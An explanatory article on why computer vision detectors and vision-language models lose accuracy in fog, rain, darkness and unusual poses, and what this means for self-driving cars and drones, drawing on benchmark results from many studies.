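# Why computer vision fails in unfamiliar conditions, and what that means for self-driving cars and drones

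## What does it mean for a vision system to be brittle?

Engineers call a vision system brittle if its performance drops sharply or unpredictably in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Computer vision turns images into descriptions of what they show, and self-driving cars and many drones rely on it to find people, vehicles, lanes and obstacles. Nearly all of them use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on large collections of labelled images. A network works best on scenes that resemble those images, and its performance can drop when the weather, light, viewpoint or scene is different.

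*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues) reports a drop of this sort, measured indoors. The researchers placed a pedestrian dummy 5 to 50 metres from a car's cameras in a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, and produced fog and rain of known strength. They then ran the images through YOLO11x, a popular detector, which is a model that finds and labels objects in an image. In dry air, it found the dummy at every distance. In rain of 80 millimetres an hour, a cloudburst, it barely detected the dummy at 40 metres and failed at 50. At 100 millimetres an hour, it failed at 40. It also failed at the longer distances when fog made visibility low. A different detector, DETR, found the dummy in both of the rain cases that YOLO11x missed, so those images still contained enough information to detect it.

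Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran several detectors on simulated drives towards a stop sign. Fog and a low sun worsened the detectors' performance the most.

### From image to brakes

A camera delivers a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second. In each grid, the detector marks boxes that may contain objects, each with a label ("person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the Ingolstadt tests, that score was the probability that the box held any object, multiplied by the probability that the object was of the stated type. Software then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold, which was 0.5 in those tests. At 40 metres in the 80-millimetre rain, YOLO11x gave the dummy a score of 0.51, just above the threshold.

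Next, a tracker links boxes from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its position and speed. Detections flicker from frame to frame, so a tracker commonly waits until several frames show the same object. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) used a similar rule, counting a test as a success only if the detector found the pedestrian in three consecutive frames. In rain, the average detection rate (the share of real objects found) was 8.3%, and a device that blew air to protect the camera from rain raised it to 41.6%. Requiring several detections in a row makes a weak detector miss even more often. If frames were independent, a detector that succeeds in 90% of them would succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, while one that succeeds in 50% of them would do so only 12.5% of the time. Real frames are not independent,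 because fog hides the same person in frame after frame.

The sensors, the detector and the tracker together form the perception system, whose output is a list of objects, positions and free space. Planning software takes that list and decides whether to brake. How early it must decide depends on the stopping distance, which Vassilev and colleagues compute as

stopping distance in metres = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

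where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 metres on slippery wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain therefore doubles the distance at which the car has to know about the pedestrian, and the same rain shortens the distance at which the detector can find one. In the heaviest Ingolstadt rain YOLO11x had lost the dummy at 40 metres. The formula describes a comfortable stop, and an emergency stop would be shorter, but the two effects still pull in opposite directions.

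A car can miss a pedestrian in some frames and still avoid a crash. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated standard European braking tests and marked the last moment at which emergency braking could begin. In one scenario, the car could detect the pedestrian only 14% of the time but still avoided the collision in 66% of runs. A few detections before that last moment are more useful than many after it.

Crash reports often don't distinguish between three kinds of failure. First, the perception system can fail to detect a pedestrian. Second, it can perceive the scene correctly while the planning software does the wrong thing. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that collided with a slowly reversing lorry. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back away, but the shuttle had no rule for that situation and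 could not drive backwards. Cummings attributes the crash to the missing rule and does not claim that the shuttle failed to detect the lorry. Third, a human supervising the automation may be looking elsewhere when either kind of error occurs.

### Three ways for conditions to differ

Let x stand for an image and y for what is really in it. The training images come from a joint probability distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of picture and content. The road supplies another, P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

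P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

The joint distribution splits in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software that sets out the general theory, sorts shifts by the factor that changes:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability that a picture has certain content given how it looks, and P(x | y) is the probability that it looks a certain way given its content.

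Fog changes P(x), the distribution of images that reach the camera. This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In the pure case, P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, does not change. A pale, low-contrast human shape still means a human, but the model was trained on few or no images like it.

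Suppose instead that a city builds bicycle lanes and the number of cyclists triples. Cyclists look the same as before, so P(x | y) is the same, but P(y) has changed. This is label shift, and it can raise the overall number of misses even though the detector is no worse at finding any single object. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called YOLO11m in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* In clear daytime scenes, it missed 24% of cars and 45% of people. At those rates, it would miss about 26% of all cars and people on a road where 10% of them are people, and about 32% where 40% are.

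Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the same appearance takes on a different meaning. For example, a road authority might adopt as a warning sign a symbol that had previously appeared only in advertising. The same pixels would then represent an instruction, and every old training image containing the symbol would have the wrong label for it. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is exactly what the model is meant to estimate.

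Covariate shift and label shift are idealisations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks, and it analyses a shift that combines them. A combined shift better describes a snowy evening, when the image is darker and whiter, fewer cyclists are out, and two strips of bare tarmac may mark the lane better than the buried paint does.

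### Misses, false alarms and averages

The miss rate is the share of real objects that a detector does not find, or 100% minus the detection rate. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there, and precision is the share of reports that are correct. Testers count an object as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the object's true outline is a large enough fraction of the total area the two cover, commonly at least half. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object reduces misses but adds false alarms.

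Most papers summarize all this in one number, mean average precision (mAP). The tester gradually lowers the threshold, plots precision against detection rate, takes the area under the curve for each type of object, and averages over the types. A perfect detector scores 1. For people in clear daylight, Mahin and colleagues' YOLO11m had a precision of 0.75, a detection rate of 0.55 and an average precision of 0.64. Its average precision was 0.57 on foggy images and 0.42 at night, which suggests that darkness may reduce detection performance more than fog does. The comparison is rough, because the clear images came from one dataset and the foggy and dark ones from another, which showed different places.

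mAP summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a car uses only one, and mAP doesn't show how many objects the detector misses at that threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) makes this point and sets a limit of 20% missed objects. With a single threshold for all weathers, the detector missed 25% in fog. In another set of images, using a threshold chosen on clear days meant missing 28% to 36% at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to act on.

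Averaging over conditions hides more still. Take a detector that misses 1% of objects in clear frames and 40% in fog, and let 98% of frames be clear and 2% foggy. With equally many objects in each frame, the overall miss rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 0.98% + 0.80% = 1.78%.

The detector misses 40% of pedestrians in fog, but only one frame in fifty is foggy, so its overall miss rate is 1.78%. A reader who saw only the overall rate would think the detector excellent, even though foggy frames account for 45% of its misses.

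Real test collections can be more lopsided than that. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) reports that foggy images make up 0.18% of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and that three other well-known datasets (Waymo, nuScenes and ONCE) contain none. With fog at 0.18%, the same detector would score 1.07% overall, which would barely reflect its 40% in fog.

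*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles reported by radar. Its precision was about 0.77 by day and 0.66 over all sessions, but only 0.27 in the evening, when street lamps and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations. Nearly three in four evening confirmations were false, although the system still confirmed every real obstacle. On the road, such errors could cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard with no real obstacle ahead.

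### Who drives, and with which sensors

The consequences of a miss depend on who is responsible for driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarises the scale. Driver assistance covers Level 2 and below. A Level 2 car can both steer and control its speed, but a human driver must constantly supervise it and be ready to take over.

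Automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5 do the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must still respond when the system alerts them to intervene. Level 4 removes that requirement as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, and Level 5 has no such limits.

A vision system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, speeds, weather, and light. The National Academies give the example of daytime driving on dry freeways. An ODD specifies where the system will operate, but someone still has to test whether the detector works in all of those conditions.

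Driverless taxis such as Waymo's usually carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Camera-only cars, most famously Tesla's, infer distance and motion from images. Small drones can carry little weight and have limited battery power, so they typically fly with one or more cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and motion sensors. Some add a short-range distance sensor.

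### Are neural networks brittle at all?

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, writes that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples include lane markings partly covered by snow and a traffic sign partly hidden by a branch. In her view, computer vision cannot fill in the missing part from experience as a human driver does.

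In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Andrew Lohn (2020) argues that calling a component brittle implies that it works very well within some bounds and breaks readily beyond them. He doubts that neural networks do either.

To judge how well image classifiers perform within their bounds, Lohn compares their error rates with the failure rates that safety standards tolerate. The best classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in a hundred images, even on test images drawn from the same source as their training images. A network that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet the loosest aviation standard he lists, one failure in a thousand hours. The National Academies make the same comparison five years later. A 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image test, while critical subsystems must fail less than about once in a billion. These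 error rates don't translate directly into crash rates, because one wrong frame rarely determines what a vehicle does and, as Lohn notes, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts.

Lohn tested how readily vision systems break by degrading a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways (including blur, noise, darkening, and patches that cover part of the image), each at ten strengths, and giving them to five networks without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though it sometimes dropped quickly. Many small patches, similar to snowflakes, reduced accuracy more than one big patch of the same total area. Lohn concludes that the decline is "not so starkly different from humans", but he did not test any humans on these pictures. The networks also only had to name the subject of a photograph, which is easier than finding a distant pedestrian in a street.

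Detectors seem to do worse than his classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a detector of small drones in progressively thicker fog. The steepest drop came at the first step, in fog a driver would call light. By moderate fog, the detection rate had fallen from 92% to 38%, and about 70% of the total loss in mAP had occurred. The decline was steep, though it did not happen all at once.

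People may disagree about whether performance declines gradually or suddenly partly because some measure a classifier's average accuracy over many images, while others measure whether a detector finds a particular object. The average can fall gradually even if each object goes abruptly from detected to missed, because a small loss of confidence can put an object below the detection threshold. In Ingolstadt, the detector found the pedestrian dummy with a confidence of 0.51 at 40 metres but did not detect it at 50.

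Both Cummings's definition and the one Lohn criticizes also depend on somebody knowing where the bounds lie. The National Academies warn that a learned model cannot be trusted outside the coverage of its training data, but add that "coverage" is hard to define, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. An engineer can write "daytime, dry freeways" into an ODD and check for those conditions, but it is much harder to check whether the next image is similar enough to the training images. A brittle system may therefore exceed its real limits while still operating within its official ones.

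## Why do vision models fail on scenes unlike their training data?

A vision system can miss a pedestrian because the camera recorded too little or because the model misinterpreted what the camera recorded. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides perception into these two steps, sensing and interpretation. Distance, darkness and obstructions limit what the sensor records. Gaps in the training data, or a camera calibrated differently from the ones that took the training images, cause the model to misinterpret it. A better model can correct a misinterpretation, but no software can recover information the camera never recorded. DETR's success in the Ingolstadt rain showed that YOLO11x had misinterpreted the images.

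### What the camera loses

Each pixel on a camera chip collects charge in proportion to the light that hits it, up to a fixed capacity, and the camera turns the total into a number, often between 0 and 255. When a low sun shines into the lens, the pixels in part of the image reach capacity, or saturate, and all give 255. A white van and the bright sky behind it then have identical values, and later processing cannot separate them. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright region but leaves the shaded side of the street nearly black. Many car cameras combine several exposures, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

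At night a camera collects few photons. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count at a pixel that receives N of them on average fluctuates by about √N. With 10,000 photons the fluctuation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 it is 10%. At 100 photons, the difference between a coat and a hedge behind it that reflects slightly more light can be as small as the noise, as happens when the coat reflects 10% less. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the picture, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

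A drop on the lens bends light from elsewhere in the scene onto the pixels behind it. The drop is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch. Falling rain changes from frame to frame, but a drop on the lens can stay in place and hide the same distant pedestrian for many frames in a row.

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own, which *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of the optics, terms airlight. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied the standard equation to street scenes:

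I = J·exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd)).

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and d is the distance in metres to the object at that pixel. A is the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, is larger for thicker fog. The factor exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that gets through.

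For two neighbouring points at the same distance, the airlight is equal and cancels out:

I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·exp(−βd).

Contrast, meaning a difference in brightness, therefore shrinks exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, and from this *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) derives a visibility of about 3/β. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast at 50 metres and 47% at 25 metres. Suppose a coat has a brightness of 40, the wall just behind it 120, and the fog 200. From 50 metres the camera records about 164 for the coat and 182 for the wall, so the difference between them falls from 80 to 18.

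The equation describes uniform fog in daylight. At night, light from the car's own headlamps crosses the fog twice, so only about 5% of it would remain after the round trip to an object 50 metres away.

In daylight, a brightness difference of 18 is usually still well above the noise, and stretching the image's contrast would make the coat visible. But a detector tuned on images in which coats differ from walls by 80 may still miss it. Part of the loss in moderate fog may therefore come from the model, while the camera fails to capture enough information only in thick fog or at long range.

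### What training rewards

Training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to make its average error over n labelled images as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the correct answer, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's answer, and L the penalty for the difference between them. Engineers then test the network on fresh images from the same source, the distribution P_train. If the test set is large enough, the error rate on it is a good estimate of the error rate on further images from P_train. The estimate may not hold for images that P_train does not produce. Those images never enter the sum, so training does not constrain the network's answers to them.

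Suppose every school bus in the training set is upright. A model could learn the rule "a yellow box with wheels underneath" or "a yellow box with wheels on one side, whichever way up". Both rules have the same average error on the training set, so minimising that error does not favour the second rule, which also works for a bus lying on its side.

Rare cases count toward a network's total training error but have little effect on it. If one training image in a thousand shows an overturned vehicle, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the network's error rate. Learning a rule that corrects one ordinary image in a hundred reduces the error rate by ten times as much.

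### Texture and shape

A cue can work on nearly every training image and still have little to do with what defines the object. The best-known experiment on such shortcuts is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard type of image network.) The researchers made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. They showed each image to people for 300 milliseconds, asked them to choose among 16 categories, and gave the same images to four networks. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three between 17% and 43%.

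Geirhos and colleagues suspected that a network could solve ImageNet without looking at whole shapes. They tested one that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and its five best guesses still included the right label for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the difference came from the training images.

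*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the texture explanation. It points out that the repainting also covered the background, which gave texture more area than shape, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. The researchers instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as edges and small parts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because by their own measurements the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

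The original test's scoring also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In their tests, networks that could choose from all the labels they had learned named the right shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the right texture in 21%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that erasing the background texture raised a network's shape score even though the shape had not changed.

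The experiments consistently show that older networks rely on small-scale detail more than people do, whether that detail counts as texture or local shape. Noise, motion blur and raindrops damage fine detail first, so relying on it is a plausible reason these networks do badly in poor conditions.

Newer networks vary in how much they rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, kept 76% of its accuracy on the shuffled images, the same share as people. Yet *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on small datasets still rely mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied on texture more than networks trained on everyday photographs, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like patterns from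 above.

### Objects in unexpected places

Networks also use the background as a cue, such as the flowers that often appear with butterflies in ImageNet. A network that has mostly seen waterbirds over water may label a land bird as a waterbird because of the lake behind it.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) explains when this goes wrong by dividing an image into the region that holds the object and the context around it. If the region gives only weak evidence, the context decides the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a faint upright shape in fog is 20 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when nobody is. At a pedestrian crossing, where the prior odds of a person being present might be 1 to 10, the shape raises them to 2 to 1. On a motorway, where the prior odds might be 1 to 1,000, it raises them only to 1 to 50. Training a network to reduce its average error pushes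 it towards the same result, although it does not calculate these odds explicitly. Concluding that nobody is there is correct for most motorway images, but wrong when a driver has got out of a broken-down car.

Li and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They first asked 50 questions about objects that suited the scene, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field. They then used the same images but asked about objects that were present but didn't suit the scene, or that suited it but were absent. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell from a perfect 100 to about 61. Guessing would score about 50. On the full set of 2,000 questions, the best of 18 models scored 79.6. Two detectors that can search for any object named in words scored about 72. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the full set takes its unexpected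 objects from the smaller ones in each image, and small objects are harder to find anyway.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 photographs with a misleading cue, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.9% of multiple-choice questions about these photographs correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The test exaggerates the weakness because the researchers built it from questions that GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, had already got wrong. The best model scored 51% on synthetic images they made with the same cues. When they trained one model to resist the cues, its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had helped it answer correctly.

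A model can also make the opposite error and report an absent object because its usual surroundings are there, which on a road would be a false alarm. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model made this error in 56% to 65% of test images without the object.

Larger models therefore still have this problem, at least up to the generation tested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites analyses in which the useful visual information was present inside the model but did not affect its answer, so the cause is not always a failure to extract that information from the image.

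### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise familiar objects from unfamiliar angles. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, against plain backgrounds. Google's Inception-v3 network correctly labelled 83% of the pictures that showed ordinary views. When the researchers turned and moved the objects at random, the network was right in 3.09% of poses for the median object. Rotating an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the network had recognised could be enough to cause an error.

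YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of images, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the errors come partly from the training photographs, because people photograph buses from the angles at which they normally see them.

The 3% figure doesn't estimate how often a car would fail, since buses on the road are rarely upside down. Alcorn and colleagues also call the task of labelling any object in any pose "ill-posed". Their retraining experiment is more troubling for engineers. After they trained a network on strange poses of the 30 objects, it mislabelled only 6.7% of random poses of those objects, but 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. The network had learned what the training objects look like from odd angles, and hardly any of this carried over to the others.

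That result makes it harder to deal with the long tail, the very large number of situations that are each rare but together fairly common, such as a lorry on its side or a person in a costume. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argues that collecting enough photographs of unusual poses is impractical at the scale of modern training sets, one of which holds 300 million images. Combinations are rarer still. If one street image in 100,000 showed an overturned lorry, and one in 500 showed fog, 300 million images would contain about six overturned lorries in fog.

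Some large pretrained models do much better on strange poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks 147 pictures and offered two labels for each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On rotated objects, people got 98.9% right and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, while the best of five networks trained only for vision got 70.1%. GPT-4 and Claude models of the same period also got much worse when the objects were rotated. The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, but on the rest the best vision-only network still got only 82% right.

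Gemini's score shows that a network can in principle recognise objects in strange poses, but Gemini had no time limit, and a car has to process each frame in a fraction of a second. People also need time: when Ollikka and colleagues showed the pictures for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks. With no limit, people took two seconds on average, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time. The extra time would fit Cummings's view that people use experience to fill in what they cannot see, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

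Newer vision models still differ widely in how well they handle extreme viewpoints. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), Meta's DINOv3 was generally the best at these viewpoints, while two other recent models, SigLIP2 and TIPS, got substantially worse. But DINOv3 was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands seen from those angles.

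### Natural and deliberate changes

Fog and overturned lorries are natural shifts, which nobody designed to fool a network. Other researchers study images deliberately altered to cause errors, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice. Error rates on altered images show what an opponent could achieve, but they do not predict how often a car will fail in bad weather. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the strange-pose experiment on the boundary between the two, because the researchers who ran it also searched for poses that would fool the network. Unaltered photographs can be just as hard. *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022) describes a collection of natural images chosen because one type of network fails on them, and networks of a completely different design failed on them too.

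### Confidence on wrong answers

A network that was unsure whenever it was wrong would be much less dangerous, because the car could slow down. But confidence scores can stay high on unfamiliar images. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each label and convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in label k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over every label the network knows. Suppose that a fire truck in an odd pose gets a raw score of 8 for "fireboat", 3 for "fire truck", and far less for everything else. The confidence in "fireboat" is then 99.3%. If every raw score were 10 points lower, the evidence for each label would be much weaker, but the confidence would still be 99.3%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. It has no way to express that none of the labels fits.

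Alcorn and colleagues' network labeled a fire truck as a fireboat with a confidence of 0.98. For the median object, the network gave 240 different wrong labels with a confidence above 0.7. Even so, its confidence was typically higher when it was right (a median of 0.41) than when it was wrong (0.21). Hendrycks likewise found that low confidence is a fairly good sign of an unfamiliar image. Confidence is useful for ranking images by risk, but any single label may be wrong even if its score is high. We can take a score of 0.9 to mean that the network is right nine times in ten only if somebody has checked that this holds in the same conditions.

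Many detectors score each label separately instead of using the formula above, so they can give an unfamiliar object a low score for every label. If all the scores are below the reporting threshold, the detector doesn't report the object, and the planning software receives the same input as it would if the road were empty.

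## How much does performance fall when conditions are changed on purpose?

Researchers measure the effect of distribution shift by testing a model in familiar conditions, changing something, and testing it again. They usually report the relative loss:

loss = (score before − score after) / score before.

A detector whose mAP falls from 0.60 to 0.45 has lost 25% of its score. In these experiments, more control tends to mean less realism. A researcher can use software to vary the fog in photographs thousands of times without changing anything else, but the fog is artificial. On a test track, the darkness, the car and its brakes are real, but there may be time for only five runs per car.

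### Altered photographs

The method goes back to ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They used software to add noise, blur, artificial fog and other damage to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and measured how much accuracy classifiers lost. Lohn's test with ten kinds of damage has the same design. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues soon applied the idea to object detectors and, as Mahin and colleagues recount, also found large losses.

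Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, ran a similar test on a small open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using an older set of driving questions with altered camera images. On questions about what was in the scene, the model got 42.8% right with the original images, 41.9% with artificial snow, 41.5% with fog, 40.1% with rain and 36.2% with darkened images. On questions about planning, snow and darkness each lowered its score by nearly 6 percentage points, while fog and rain lowered it by about 1 point or less. On questions about prediction, it did slightly better with rain and snow than with the original images.

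A small drop in accuracy is hard to interpret when a model already gets more than half its answers wrong on undamaged images. If it partly guesses from the wording of the question, damaging the image cannot lower its accuracy much.

Artificial fog also differs from real fog. The software starts with a photograph taken in clear weather, so the road is dry, the other drivers have not slowed down, and the camera's exposure is set for a bright day. Simple filters add the same amount of fog at every distance, but real fog removes far more contrast from a distant pedestrian than from a near one. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves out the headlight glare and photon noise of a real night.

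### Photographs of real bad weather

Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors on photographs of real weather. They trained the detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, with no training on bad weather, then tested them on 3,563 other clear pictures and on photographs from ACDC, a collection from ETH Zurich. The ACDC photographs were 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table shows each detector's mAP, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

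| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 63% |

In fog, YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10%, but its score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, which was enough to cancel out that loss in the average. The average gives every type of object the same weight, although the foggy photographs contained 2,134 cars and only 23 buses. This is why fog seems to do almost no harm here, which is surprising after the Ingolstadt tests.

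Buses probably score higher in fog because the two collections show different streets, not because fog makes buses easier to see. The clear test pictures contain about 11 labelled cars each, while the foggy ones contain about 4, and a detector usually does better on a less crowded street because fewer objects overlap. The rain, snow and night photographs are similarly uncrowded. If that made them easier, the table understates how much the conditions reduce performance. Mahin and colleagues have no clear-weather score for the ACDC streets, so they cannot separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the streets.

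Rare objects, by contrast, make the losses at night look larger than they are. The night photographs contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the three YOLO detectors found five of the 22 trucks, and finding one more would have raised its detection rate for trucks by 4.5 percentage points. If we average over cars and people only, YOLO11m lost 27% at night instead of 54%. That is still a serious loss. Its miss rate rose from 24% to 40% for cars and from 45% to 64% for people.

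The ranking of the detectors depends on how one measures robustness. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions, while YOLO11m kept 75%. YOLO11m was still the better detector in bad weather, with an average mAP of 0.51 against 0.45. At night, 82% of the cars that Faster R-CNN reported were false alarms, compared with 31% for YOLO11m. DETR lost the most, but it scored only 0.28 on clear days, so it had probably not learned the task well.

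Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence scores remained accurate. They grouped each detector's reports by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of reports that were correct. For the YOLO detectors, the average gap was about 2 percentage points or less in every condition. For DETR, it was 44 points on clear days and 58 at night. So a detector's confidence can stay accurate in weather absent from its training data. The measure covers only the objects that a detector reports, though, and at night YOLO11m missed almost two thirds of the people.

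### Bad weather within one collection

Yan and colleagues took all the images for their main test from K-Radar, a collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings made in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. They wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about some 1,300 moments from these recordings and put them to 15 existing vision-language models. Because such models accept only pictures and text, the researchers turned the lidar and radar measurements into overhead pictures of the scene.

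For some questions, models had to say whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. Yan and colleagues conclude that most models got worse at this in bad weather, but their figures are mixed. GPT-5 got 39.6% right in normal weather, 39.1% in rain and 37.8% in fog, but 48.2% in snow and 53.6% in sleet. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in fog. For two other models, the figures for all five kinds of weather are identical to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

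GPT-5 may have done better in sleet because "partly" or "not at all" is more often the correct answer there. A model that tends to give those answers would score higher in bad weather without recognizing what is in the images any better.

The clearest evidence of a drop in performance comes from Yan and colleagues, who first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on normal weather only, by day and by night. On the same questions about what each sensor could observe, the resulting model scored 65.4% in normal weather, 60.4% in rain, 53.5% in fog, 38.4% in sleet and 37.1% in snow. After a second stage of training on bad-weather scenes, it scored between 63% and 68% in all five conditions.

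The second stage raised the score by less than 3 points in normal weather and by 26 in snow, so most of the original loss in snow probably came from a lack of suitable training. The images still contained enough information to answer the questions. However, the second stage used a different training method. It also covered the same kinds of weather as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would cope with conditions it wasn't trained on.

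Other questions tested decisions. When visibility was poor and the model had to choose a fallback action, GPT-5 picked the right one 92% of the time and Gemini nearly 100%. But GPT-5 identified the most dangerous object or region only 53% of the time, and Gemini 68%. They scored 54% and 72% at judging whether a proposed path was safe. The models seem to respond to bad weather with caution without reliably identifying the danger. Since the safe fallback is usually the cautious one, a model could do well on the fallback questions by always choosing caution, but a car that did this would often brake unnecessarily.

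Gemini had the best average of the existing models in all three parts of the test. It had helped refine the questions and the labels that the correct answers were based on, which may have given it an advantage, although human annotators checked the questions afterwards.

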